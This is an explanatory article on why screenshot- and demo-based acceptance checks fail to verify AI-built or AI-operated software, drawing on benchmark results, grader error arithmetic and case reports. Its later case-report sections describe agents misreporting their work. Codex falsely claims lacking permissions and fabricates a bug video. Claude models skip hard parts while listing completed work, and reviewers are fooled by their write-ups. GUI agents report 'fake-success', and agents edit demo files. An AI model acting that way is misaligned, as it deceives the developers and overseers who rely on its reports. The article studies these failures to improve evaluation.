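# When looking right is enough to pass: appearance-based acceptance checks for AI coding, design and computer-use agents

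## What a screenshot or demo can and cannot establish

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. People use agents to build web pages and whole applications from a written request or a picture of a design, and to operate existing software, for instance to change a patient's phone number in a dental practice's records. In both kinds of work, an acceptance criterion is a stated condition that the result must meet to count as done. A grader is the person or model that decides whether the result meets it; many papers say "judge" or "verifier". Model graders are often vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

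*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 web-building tasks, has 784 criteria. Only 129 of them concern presence, such as whether the home page has a search bar. Others concern function, such as whether the price and stock figures change when the shopper picks a different variant of a product, or robustness, such as whether an order for more items than the shop has in stock brings up an error message. A screenshot of the home page is enough to check for the search bar, but not to check function or robustness, which depend on what happens after somebody does something.

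An appearance-only check uses only what is visible in a screenshot, a video, or a demo that the grader watches but does not operate. A functional check operates the software or reads its stored data, then compares the effect with what the user asked for. A person, a script or a browser agent (an agent that clicks and types in a web page) can operate the software. The stored data show persisted state, which is whatever remains after an action, such as files, database rows and settings. If an agent operated the software for a user, the grader may also have the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's actions, screenshots and messages.

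Some products make display evidence central to acceptance. In February 2026, Nelle and Robbins announced in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that agents in the code editor Cursor would test their changes on virtual machines and attach videos, screenshots and logs so that developers could quickly validate the work. More than 30% of the code changes merged by the company behind Cursor already came from such agents. Cursor's product page, *The next level of autonomy*, has the heading "Demos over diffs" (a diff is a line-by-line listing of code changes). The agent operates the software, but a developer who only watches the video is making an appearance-only check.

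### A note form in three versions

*Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), an article by a developer who works with coding agents, includes an exercise with a small note form. Before implementation, the exercise specifies the message the page should show, "Saved N001", and the exact record that should exist afterwards, with the text "Return the library book". It then deliberately breaks the form so that the success message appears with no record in one variant and with the wrong record in another.

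A slightly altered form shows what each kind of check can distinguish. When the user types a note and clicks Save, the text should go in the database's body column rather than its title column.

- Version A writes it there.
- Version B shows "Saved", adds the note to the list on the page, and writes nothing to the database.
- Version C shows the same message and the same list, but writes the text into the title column. The list prints title and body one after the other in the same type, so a note in the wrong column looks no different.

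| Check | Version A | Version B | Version C | What it tells apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screenshot | Empty form | Empty form | Empty form | Nothing |
| Screenshot after clicking Save | "Saved", note in list | "Saved", note in list | "Saved", note in list | Nothing |
| Reload of the page | Note in list | List empty | Note in list | B from A and C |
| Database read | Text in body | No row | Text in title | All three |

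Version B loses the note as soon as the user closes the tab. Version C keeps it, but a search or export that reads the body column will miss it, perhaps months later. If the list printed only the body, a reload would expose version C too, so what a reload can detect depends on how the page displays its data. In the original exercise, a note that survives a reload may still vanish when the server restarts, because the server holds its records in memory.

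Even a database query can miss errors if it checks only for the intended change. If a form saved a new note but deleted yesterday's, a query for the new row would still pass. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate old desktop programs, compares snapshots of the database from before and after the run. On tasks that should change something, it requires the intended change and no unexpected changes to the files, rows and application state it monitors, and it disregards the agent's own report of success. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface components, requires them to commit their changes. If a component has a Save or Apply button, having the right value selected on the screen does not count until the agent has pressed the button.

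### Two states, one display

The first two rows of the table are cases of a general argument. At the moment of the check, the delivered work has a complete state s, which consists of its code, stored data and whatever is on the screen. The display alone is o = render(s). An appearance-only check is a function C that takes o and returns pass or fail, so its verdict on s is C(render(s)).

If two states s and s′ display alike, so that render(s) = render(s′), a check C that depends only on the rendering gives both the same verdict. If s works and s′ does not, that verdict is wrong for one of them. The result is a false pass (accepting failed work) if C passes both, or a false fail (rejecting working output) if C fails both.

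The same limit applies to any grader C, including a larger VLM or a panel of experts. It also applies if the grader gives different answers to the same question, as models do. If C passes the display o with probability p, it wrongly accepts s′ with probability p and wrongly rejects s with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, so a stricter prompt can reduce wrong acceptances only by increasing wrong rejections.

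The argument depends on such pairs being common enough to matter, and published examples show that they occur. *UI2App* (2026), a benchmark that gives models screenshots of an application and asks for a working one, describes six generated versions of a language-learning quiz. All six displayed the same answer tiles and button, but one worked, one partly worked and four were static. *FlowCheck* (2026) mentions an agent that generated search and history interfaces without creating the database tables they required, which is close to version B of the note form. In an audit of web applications from 12 systems, *VISTA* (2026) found at least one control with no detectable response in 90.1% of the scored deliveries. That figure counts an application with one dead button the same as an application where nothing works, so it measures how common the defect is but gives little indication of its severity.

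Broken work often looks broken. One model's dashboard in *UI2App* left out two whole sections of the original, which anyone comparing the screenshots will notice. The display is therefore evidence, but only statistical evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this case for human evaluators. Each state s produces an observation O(s), and several states may produce the same one. The evaluator forms a belief, a probability distribution over what could lie behind the observation, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. In the paper's example, an agent installs software and redirects the error messages to a place where the system discards them. An evaluator who finds no error message cannot tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never touched the system, and an optimistic evaluator will rate the run too highly.

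If nine in ten forms that look like the note form really save, a grader who passes all of them will be right nine times in ten, which may be accurate enough for many purposes. But the grader is then relying on knowledge about forms in general, and the screenshot gives no evidence about whether this particular form is one that doesn't save.

*HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the screenshot judge as ŷ = f(I(s₁), …, I(sₖ)), where each I(sᵢ) is the rendered frame at one sampled state of the browser. A video supplies more frames, and two applications that look alike in one frame may differ in the next. But the grader still cannot distinguish two applications that produce the same frames throughout. The length of a video therefore matters less than the actions in it, and in a demo, whoever made the recording chose those actions. A ten-second clip that includes a reload is enough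 to distinguish version B of the note form from version A, but a ten-minute tour without one is not.

The recording must also be accurate. The programmer Simon Willison has agents write demo documents with a tool called Showboat, which puts real command output and screenshots into a text file. He has caught agents editing the file directly, which could leave it with output that does not reflect what happened.

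Wu and colleagues' remedy is to let the evaluator carry out a sequence of actions and keep a visual and a behavioural record of each step. The behavioural record includes the result of a test click, the browser's internal tree of page elements, and any error messages in its console. Two pages can have the same frames but different behavioural records.

A check that reads only stored data has the same kind of gap. It gives the same verdict on any two applications whose databases match, even if their interfaces differ. In the note-form exercise, an overlay covers the Submit button, but the expected record is already in memory, so a check of the state alone would pass. The attempted click fails because of the overlay, which is visible in the screenshot.

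### Counting a grader's mistakes

How much false passes distort a reported score depends on both the grader and the work it grades. Two rates describe the grader: recall, the share of truly good work it passes, and the false positive rate, the share of truly failed work it passes. A user who sees a pass wants to know the precision, which is the share of passed work that is truly good.

In a hypothetical example, an agent actually succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and a grader passes 90% of the successes and 22% of the failures. The same grader then checks 100 runs of a better agent, which succeeds in 80.

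| | 40 true successes | 80 true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that pass (90%) | 36 | 72 |
| Failures that pass (22%) | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| Reported success rate | 49% | 76% |
| Precision | 73% | 94% |

The grader is identical in both columns, so precision rises from 73% to 94% only because there are fewer failures to pass by mistake. If b is the true success rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, the reported rate is rb + f(1 − b), and precision is rb divided by that sum. If only 10 of the 100 runs had succeeded, the reported rate would have been 29% and precision 31%, so more than two-thirds of the passes would have been wrong. A precision figure from one set of tasks therefore does not apply to a harder set.

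The false positive rate, the share of failed runs that the grader passes, is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are false. In the first column, the false positive rate is 22%, and 27% of passes are false. Overall accuracy can also mislead. This grader gives the right verdict on 83 of the first 100 runs, yet it raises the agent's score by nine points.

The grader can also underestimate success. It reports 76% for the better agent when the true rate is 80%, because false fails now outnumber false passes. The two cancel at a true success rate of about 69%. The grader always shrinks differences between agents, because it multiplies each real difference by r − f, here 0.68. The real gap of 40 points between these two agents is therefore reported as 27. If r and f are known and stable, one can recover the true success rate b by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result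 by r − f.

This correction can't be used for look-alikes, meaning runs that all display alike. The grader passes good and bad work among them at the same rate, so r = f and the divisor is zero. An agent that always succeeds would get the same reported score as one that always fails, and the precision of a pass equals the true success rate.

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they treat as true, which usually come from experts or from a benchmark's own program. These labels need the same scrutiny as the grader. If the experts looked only at screenshots, a grader could agree with them perfectly and still pass version B of the note form every time.

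### Why appearance is in use at all

The plainest reason to check a screenshot instead of operating the application is that it takes less time and money. A person can check a screenshot in seconds. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose grader launches each generated site in a real browser and writes its own tests. It reports an average of $4.66 per task for its most reliable judge model and $1.02 for the cheapest, though these averages include editing and repair tasks, which the grader judges from patches and screenshots. *LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the appearance of pages from every model it could, but ran browser tests on only a subset of the models because of the expense.

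Checking a screenshot also requires no knowledge of the implementation. Two programmers can produce the same page from different code, and the same image comparison works for both. A test script has to locate elements on the page, and a search for "Submit" is ambiguous if there are two Submit buttons. A database check requires access to the database and some knowledge of its columns. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, FrontendBench, for avoiding the problem of locating elements by specifying their names in its prompts, which real users do not do.

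A screenshot is the right evidence when the request is about appearance, as when a client wants a dark blue header with the logo on the left. The grader in *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark of web development by conversation, is instructed to reach the relevant part of the site, then judge purely static features such as colour and layout from the screenshot and everything else through real interactions. Lei and colleagues note that scripted tests can confirm that a button triggers the right function but cannot assess whether the layout is any good.

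Early benchmarks in this area were designed to measure appearance. In *Design2Code*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models screenshots of 484 real web pages and asked for code that would reproduce them. They compared the two renderings with CLIP, an image model that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists, and with four finer scores: how much of the area of the page's visual blocks had a counterpart, and how well the matched blocks agreed in text, position and colour. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 93.0 for blocks and 98.2 for text. Human annotators judged 49% of the pages from an older model, GPT-4V, close enough to the originals in appearance and content to replace them. A page whose buttons do nothing could earn full marks on all of these measures, and the paper lists extending the work to dynamic pages, with an evaluation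 of interactive functions, as future work. Later work replaced part of the calculation with a VLM's judgement. In *UI2Code^N* (2025), the model o4-mini compares the reference with the rendering and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, which makes the check more flexible but gives it the same input.

In 2025, benchmarks began to test pages by interacting with them. WebGen-Bench had a web-navigation agent carry out test cases written in plain language. IWR-Bench, as *InterWebCoder* (2026) describes it, replays a known sequence of user actions on the generated page and weights function at 0.7 and appearance at 0.3. A VLM still grades each action by comparing screenshots from before and after, so the note form's version B would pass unless the sequence included a reload. Zhao and colleagues separate appearance from function more fully. Their visual test treats buttons and menus as static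 pictures, and their functional test doesn't require the page to resemble the original.

Many papers now report visual and functional scores side by side, and some also combine them. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026) reports two scores on the Vision2Web benchmark, a visual score from a VLM and the percentage of expert-written test cases that pass. For interactive tasks, the headline figure is the plain average of the two. A site that scores 90 for looks and 30 for function therefore gets the same 60 as a site that scores 60 on each, although a user who needs the site to work would prefer the second.

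## How often generated applications fail when someone operates them

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) tests 16 models by giving them short descriptions of web applications and having a browser agent use what they build. The 100 specifications include a habit tracker, a site for reserving parking, and an internal tool for approving purchase requests. Half are public, and the other half form the test set. Each specification reads as if a non-technical user had written it and contains only what a model needs to pass the tests. For each application, a model has up to five hours, a terminal, a browser, and sandbox versions of services such as a database, email and card payments.

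The tests are 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps, an average of about 10.5 per workflow. In one workflow for a social media site, the browser agent creates an account, writes a post, comments on it and signs out. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, opens a new browser session for each workflow, and marks every substep as passed or failed. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps pass. An application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, or zero if the application doesn't start. A model's score is the average over the 50 test applications.

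Under the 90% rule, a workflow of nine substeps fails if any substep fails, because eight out of nine is only 89%, but a workflow of ten still passes if any one substep fails. Suppose a ten-step workflow for the note form ended with reloading the page and looking for the note. Version B of the form, which stores nothing, would fail that last step and still pass the workflow.

In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 57.6%, and the weakest of the 16 models scored 1.2%. On the 3 December 2026 leaderboard in Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 83.52%, and two other models are above 80%.

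These two best scores are on different scales. In version 1.1.1, which Vals AI released on 23 November, a workflow passes only if every substep succeeds. This version also uses a newer browser agent, and Vals AI repaired or removed test steps that were impossible or ambiguous. A second judge model now reviews each failed check against the screenshots and other recorded evidence, and the failure counts only if that evidence supports it. The stricter pass rule lowers scores, while the repairs and the review can raise them. When Vals AI regraded applications that models had already built, all the scores fell. Claude Fable 5.2 would therefore probably have scored higher under the old rule, and the improvement since March is probably larger than the 22 points between the two figures.

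The second judge reviews only failures, so it removes some false fails but no false passes. The remaining errors are therefore more likely than before to make an application look better than it is. Even so, about one workflow in six fails in the average application from the best model.

### What fails, and in which applications

Tran and colleagues classified the failed workflows of all 16 models, leaving out applications that never started.

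| Failure class | Share of failed workflows | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | The application lacks something in the specification |
| Authorization | 20.4% | Sign-up or login does not work, or the user gets the wrong role |
| Validation or policy block | 14.8% | The application refuses an action it should allow |
| Rendering or navigation | 6.0% | Something does not appear, or a page is out of reach |
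| Data and backend logic | 1.9% | The application writes incorrect data |
| Other | 10.2% | |

Faults in what the page displays fall mainly in the rendering class, the second smallest named class. A login form that rejects every user can look perfect, as can a page whose database rules stop a record's owner from changing it. Authorization failures and blocked actions together make up 35.2%. Missing features are harder to place because the classification doesn't separate absent controls from controls that do nothing. A reviewer with the specification would notice a missing search bar in a screenshot, but not a search bar that doesn't work.

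Data faults are probably more common than the 1.9% figure suggests. The browser agent judges only what it can see in the interface, so it would miss version C of the note form, which stores the text in the wrong column but displays it normally. Earlier failures also hide later ones, since a user who can't log in never gets to save anything. The shares are also based on workflows rather than defects. Each workflow uses its own account, so one broken sign-up page can make every workflow of an application fail and be counted many times in the table.

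Scores cluster near the two ends of the scale. When GPT-5.3-Codex's applications are sorted into eight equal score bands, the lowest and highest bands contain the most applications. The share of applications that scored zero was 12.8% for the five best models and 73.2% for the five worst. For the five worst, 14.0% of applications didn't start, which never happened with the five best. Tran and colleagues conclude that better models improve the average mainly by producing fewer zeros. So when a model averages 60%, few of its applications score near 60%, and a user is more likely to get one that mostly works or one that hardly works at all.

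Applications built by the five best models passed about 56% of workflows on average, but only 8.8% of those applications passed every workflow, even under the lenient rule. Applications that needed outside services did worst. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on applications that needed neither email nor payments and 30% on the seven that needed both.

Results also depend on which build the user gets. Tran and colleagues had three models build the same six applications five times each, and separately graded one fixed set of builds five times. Most of the variation came from the building rather than the grading, so one impressive build is weak evidence about the next one from the same model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the five rounds of new builds averaged 19%, while the fixed set averaged 38%.

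Models that used the browser more while building scored higher. Across the 16 models, browser calls per application correlated with accuracy at 0.72, and this did not change when Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model took. The number of file edits barely correlated with accuracy (0.09).

This correlation fits the idea that agents build better software when they operate it themselves, but doesn't prove it, because nobody controlled how much each model tested. A more capable model may both write better code and check it more often. Causation could also run the other way, since a model whose application won't start has no pages to click through. Some browser calls may have been for reading documentation. With only 16 models, the standard 95% confidence interval around 0.72 is also wide, from about 0.35 to 0.90. An experiment that gave the same model the same specifications with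 and without a browser would provide stronger evidence than more leaderboard entries.

### Looks and function on the same benchmark

Vibe Code Bench doesn't measure appearance, so it can't show how many of the failures looked finished. Several other benchmarks score both appearance and function. The first was *WebGen-Bench*, in which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had coding agents build websites from written instructions. Each of its 647 test cases pairs an action with an expected outcome. GPT-4o drafted the cases, and people filtered and corrected them. The best combination they tried, the coding agent Bolt.diy running on DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.8% on these tests.

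Later work, including the training study *WebGen-R1* (2026), also uses the benchmark to measure appearance. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), an agent that inspects the rendered interface while it works scored 41.8% for function and 3.96 for appearance. Bolt.diy scored 31.8% and 2.74, so appearance and function can improve together. With both agents, 14.7% of the test cases failed because the website didn't start.

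*LongWebBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, covers pages more than three screens tall. GPT-4o compares the generated page with the original and marks page length, overall layout, section order, styling and information density from 0 to 10. The visual score is the average of the five marks.

In the functional test, one agent carries out prescribed steps in a browser while another checks the result. The test yields three rates. Step success is the share of steps that the agent can carry out and that cause the expected change. Task success is the share of tasks in which every step works and the outcome is right, and page success is the share of pages on which every task succeeds. The table shows the results for models that received the screenshot in screen-sized pieces.

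| Model | Visual score (0–10) | Step success | Task success | Page success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.22 | 87.9% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.74 | 86.5% | 55.5% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 5.96 | 64.2% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.85 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.2% |

The models whose applications look better here also produce applications that work better, so appearance is some evidence of function. But the models differ much more in function than in appearance. Between Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6V, the visual score drops by about a sixth and task success by almost half.

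The failure rate in the table also depends heavily on the unit counted. For the same model, 12% of steps, 41% of tasks and 79% of pages fail. The rate rises mostly because failures accumulate, since 73% of tasks have four or more steps and each page has about four tasks. If tasks succeeded independently of each other, a 59% task success rate would leave about 13% of pages with no failure. The actual figure is 21%, so failures cluster on some pages, much as they do in Vibe Code Bench. The test conditions were also comparatively easy, because Zhao and colleagues excluded any task that depends on a server or an external database.

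*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 static pages, 66 interactive sites without a backend, and 27 full-stack sites, which need a working one. (The machine-learning conference ICML lists the work as *VisionWebDev*.) The visual score averages a VLM's marks for how well each block of a page matches the design. For the functional score, a browser agent runs expert-written tests, each specifying an objective, the actions to take and what counts as success. The results below are for models working within OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents.

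| Model | Static pages: visual | Interactive sites: visual / functional | Full-stack sites: visual / functional | Full-stack sites that started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.8 | 29.7 / 40.7 | 11.7 / 22.6 | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 / 66.7 | 38.4 / 57.6 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 23.9 / 61.4 | 18.3 / 49.7 | 100% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best of the three models at reproducing static pages, but on full-stack sites it passed fewer than half as many tests as either of the others. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 full-stack sites, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5's sites all started but failed half their tests, so loading successfully is also weak evidence that a site works.

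The functional scores are higher than the visual ones throughout, but this doesn't mean that the sites worked better than they looked, because the functional score is a percentage of tests passed and the visual score is an average mark for resemblance to the design. Broken navigation can also lower the visual score, since the agent has to reach a page before the VLM can compare it with the design.

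On the full-stack sites, He and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66.3% of the tests for navigation, 43.6% for creating, changing and deleting records, and 33.3% for files and media. The weakest categories are mostly those whose results are hardest to see in a screenshot of the finished page. He and colleagues also list incomplete database storage among the stronger agents' remaining errors, the same fault as in version B of the note form.

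Newer models do better on the 66 interactive sites, and their results show more clearly that looks and function are separate. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports functional scores between 64.4 and 67.1 for five systems: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, MiMo-V2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and the paper's own WebCoder-27B. Their visual scores range from 35.6 to 59.1. WebCoder-27B has a much higher visual score than Qwen3.5-397B (57.7 against 35.6), although both have a functional score of 67.1. Their failures also differ despite the equal functional scores. All of Qwen's sites started, but only 80.3% of WebCoder's did. Since a missing site counts as zero, the WebCoder sites that started must have passed roughly 84% of their tests, compared with 67.1% for Qwen's.

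*WebCompass* has 326 tasks in which a model generates a site from text, images or video. A grading agent scores whether the site runs, whether it behaves as specified, and how well it is designed. Lei and colleagues write that design is the weakest of the three for all ten models, in both generation and editing. Their results table supports this for editing, but in generation eight of the ten models score lower on specified behaviour than on design. The two exceptions are Claude Opus 4.5 (69.0 for behaviour, 62.3 for design) and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has the best design score, 64.1, but scores only 55.8 for behaviour, so a check of appearance alone would rank it above Claude Opus 4.5.

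WebCompass combines its checklist items with a harmonic mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven, so none of these scores is the share of requirements met. If a site gets full marks on one ten-point item and zero on another, the formula counts the zero as one point and gives 18 out of 100, whereas an ordinary average would give 50.

Two smaller benchmarks report the same gap between appearance and behaviour for other kinds of page. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) tested six models on reproducing 103 pages with 871 recorded actions, and they matched the pages' appearance much better than their behaviour. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which asks for interactive illustrations of scientific papers, found that models reliably produce pages that compile and look complete but struggle to make them respond coherently.

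### The share that looks right and fails

To judge how far an appearance-only check can mislead, one needs to distinguish three quantities:

- the share of applications that fail, 1 − b, where b is the true success rate
- the share that look right, which I'll call a for appearance
- the share that look right and fail, j.

Only j counts the work that a reviewer would wrongly accept on sight. Knowing a and b limits it to a range:

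max(0, a − b) ≤ j ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

Suppose that 90 of 100 applications look right and 60 work. Then between 30 and 40 look right but fail, because at most 60 of the 90 can work and only 40 applications fail in total. If only 50 looked right, the range would be 0 to 40, and we could infer almost nothing about j from the two figures. If every working application also looks right, j is exactly a − b.

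In the formulas below, a is the share of applications that look right, b is the share that work, and j is the share that look right but fail when someone operates them. A reviewer who passes every application that looks right has a false positive rate of j/(1 − b), and j/a of the applications they pass don't work. Both figures depend on j, so a high failure rate alone doesn't determine either.

Vibe Code Bench gives only the first quantity. LongWebBench can't give the third, because its visual scores come from 490 pages and its functional scores from a separate set of 129. Vision2Web and WebCompass score looks and function on the same sites, so their site-by-site results could yield j once someone sets the visual score that counts as looking right. The published averages aren't enough to calculate j. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's full-stack sites have averages of 38.4 and 57.6, which give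 a lower bound of zero on j.

Average scores for looks and interaction tell us more about individual applications when they are far apart, as in *UI2App*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best visual score of six models, 73.2 out of 100, but scored 8.1 for interaction. Given those averages, at least 46% of its applications must have scored 50 or more for looks, and at most 16% can have done so for interaction. At least 30% of the applications, or 29 of the 95, must therefore have scored 50 or more for looks but below 50 for interaction. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, and raising it to 60 for looks lowers the minimum from 30% to 17%.

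The benchmark is also unusually demanding, because the models had to infer from screenshots alone what each control should do. Its main interaction scores come from a model that read the source code and looked at screenshots. Experts who operated 45 of the applications ranked the six models in the same order as those scores.

*PhishGen* (2026) gives a much tighter range. It studies whether language models can produce phishing sites, which imitate a real login page to steal passwords. Of the generated sites, 96.2% were visually valid, but only 38.7% worked from end to end. It isn't clear whether the second percentage refers to all sites or only to the visually valid ones. On the first reading, at least 57.5% of all sites looked right and failed, and on the second, 59.0% did. Either way, a reviewer who passed every visually valid site would have passed about 94% of the failures. In 7,061 cases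 the site didn't save what the visitor entered. Phishing pages copy a familiar design and need a small but working backend, so these percentages may differ for other applications.

*VISTA* comes closest to measuring the third quantity directly, though for individual controls rather than whole applications. Its evaluator gives each of 3,253 annotated buttons, links and fields a score L between 0 and 1 for being in the right place, and a score B for doing the right thing. It reports the averages of L and L × B. The difference is the average of L × (1 − B), which is the credit given to controls that are in place but don't work.

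| Agent | Placement (L) | Placement and behaviour (L × B) | In place but not working | Share of placement credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.602 | 0.223 | 0.379 | 63% |
| Claude Opus | 0.595 | 0.261 | 0.334 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.543 | 0.251 | 0.292 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.505 | 0.233 | 0.272 | 54% |

For every agent, more than half of the credit for placement went to controls that failed their behaviour check. GPT-5.5 placed controls best and its pages resembled the designs most closely, but it had the lowest behaviour score of the four. The scores give partial credit, and the evaluator's automatic probes can give the wrong result for an unusual control, so 63% is not the exact share of controls that don't work. All four agents are older than the models at the top of the December leaderboard, and newer ones may well produce fewer controls that don't work.

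## Case reports from everyday use of agents

Unlike benchmark results, case reports come from people's own work with agents rather than tasks set by researchers. A good one describes a single failure in detail, including what the agent did, what the person saw, and how the error was discovered. One such case is enough to establish that a failure happens and how, but not how often, because nobody counted the times when nothing went wrong.

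### A staged video of a bug

Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes looking for the commit (a saved change to the code) that caused a bug in a user interface. The code had no tests, so in mid-2025 Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search a range of dates. Codex first named a commit from after that range, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, then a plausible one. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, it replied that it had written a test and confirmed the commit.

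Luu then asked for a video of the full application in the normal test browser. Codex replied, falsely, that it lacked the permissions, and offered a recording made with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser by script. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found it convincing but felt that something was wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand in the versions before and after the commit and discovered that the video was fabricated. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce a fake version of the bug.

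Codex's video showed something that really ran, so the footage didn't need doctoring, but what ran wasn't Luu's application. Watching the video more closely would have been little help, but reading the code behind the recording could have exposed the fabrication. The case doesn't show whether the request for a video prompted the fabrication, since Codex had already reported a confirming test. Testing that would require a controlled experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only the evidence the agent must supply.

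Luu still asks agents for videos. Agents searching for bugs report some that don't exist, and Luu found that requiring an artefact such as a video reduces these false reports somewhat. Having an agent review the artefact reduces them further, as does independent review from different angles, such as checking both the video and the test code that produces it. Luu gives no figures for these steps, but does give a rough one for explanations of when a bug was introduced, the kind of question that Codex got wrong. Often about half of the agents' explanations were completely incorrect, and making agents test them by running code removed most of the incorrect ones.

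Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a first-hand account from April 2026 of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, is less encouraging about review. The models often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and delivered long lists of what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks. When asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. A separate AI reviewer described straightforward work reasonably well. But reviewers sometimes concluded from a write-up that a model had accomplished something when it hadn't, occasionally even when they had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

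The two accounts concern different work. A reported bug is comparatively easy to check, because someone can run the software and see whether the bug appears. The Redwood Research account is mostly about very difficult, hard-to-check tasks, often in long unsupervised runs, and it acknowledges that this makes the problems more common and more visible than in typical use.

### Plausible screens and wrong logic

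Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications step by step with five coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit. In January 2026 it sorted the hundreds of failures it had recorded into nine patterns. Some patterns are visible at once, such as a calendar whose days appear in a single column instead of a grid, while others, such as duplicated code, never show on the screen. Errors in business rules, data handling, connections to outside services and error handling are the most likely to leave a page that looks normal.

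In the lab's example of a business-rule error, a shop should take 10% off the whole order when the order exceeds $40. The agent instead takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. Some invented carts show when the difference appears:

| Cart | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| One item at $50 | $45 | $45 |
| One at $50, one at $30 | $72 | $75 |
| Three at $20 | $54 | $60 |

A demo with the first cart passes, even if the reviewer operates the shop personally. The other two carts show the wrong total on screen, so a reviewer who knows the rule and does the sum can catch the error from a screenshot. The error is easy to miss, but it is visible, unlike the misplaced text in version C of the note form.

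Two of the lab's other examples come from a journaling app with a button that generates a summary of the user's entry. In one, the agent used a placeholder instead of asking for a real key for the outside AI service. The call failed, and the page displayed built-in text beginning "Today was a good day", which could pass for a summary of a cheerful entry. Testing two very different entries would expose the problem, because both would produce the same text. In the other, the code caught an error and wrote it to the browser's developer console, while the page stayed on "Generating…". A screenshot taken one second after the click would look the same whether or not the feature worked.

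DAPLab contrasts the "silent" bugs of agent-built applications with traditional bugs, which it calls visible. Its own examples don't support such a sharp contrast, since anyone can see the misshapen calendar. The lab's table records which patterns appeared with each tool but not how often, so it doesn't show what share of the failures was silent. The tests date from November 2025 or earlier, and current tools may fail differently.

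### Agents that operate software and report success

An agent that operates existing software through its graphical user interface (GUI) depends on a layer of code between the model and the screen. This code takes screenshots, turns the model's choices into clicks and keystrokes, and reports whether an action worked. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 335 failures of this layer from 40 open-source applications. In one, an agent had to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked where it saw the Send button, but its own transparent status window covered that spot and received the click, so the message was never sent.

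The 335 failures fall into 11 patterns, which Shao and colleagues group by the stage at which the process first goes wrong.

| Stage | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | The agent tries to tap element 70 when the screen has 66 |
| Planning the next step | 104 | The agent repeats an action that changes nothing |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | The agent types before the text field is active |
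| Reporting the effect | 61 | The tool reports success before the screen has changed |

Incorrect results occurred in 86.6% of the failures. In 119 cases, or 36%, the software behaved wrongly without a crash or any other signal that stopped the run.

The paper calls some cases "fake-success." One agent said it had saved a file but never wrote it. Another reported a switch in the interface although nothing had changed. The paper counts these cases together with attempts to act on things that don't exist. It found this broader pattern in 13 applications, with an average of 2.69 cases each, or about 35 in all.

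Sometimes a false success comes from the agent's code rather than the model's misjudgement. In Skyvern, a web agent that Shao and colleagues examined separately, a helper function performs an action and immediately marks it as completed without looking at the page again. The record would therefore read "completed" even if a click had done nothing.

The collection is good evidence that each failure is real, but not of how common it is. From about 2,000 issue reports, the researchers selected 208 candidates and confirmed 99 by studying developers' discussions and fixes or by reproducing the failure. They then searched the other 39 applications for each of the 99 mistakes and added every further case they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335. About 70% of the collection therefore comes from this search rather than from users' complaints. The researchers also chose only applications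 with enough issue reports and code to study. Their finding that 90% of the applications had more than one type of defect may not hold for agents in general, and it doesn't measure what share of runs fail.

A developer who repeatedly had agents log in to a practice website recorded a false success by the model Llama-3.3-70B. The model entered the username and password, clicked Login, and correctly took the new Logout link as a sign that it had succeeded. It then clicked the Logout link, which made the page show a Login link again, and its final report cited the Login link as evidence of a successful login.

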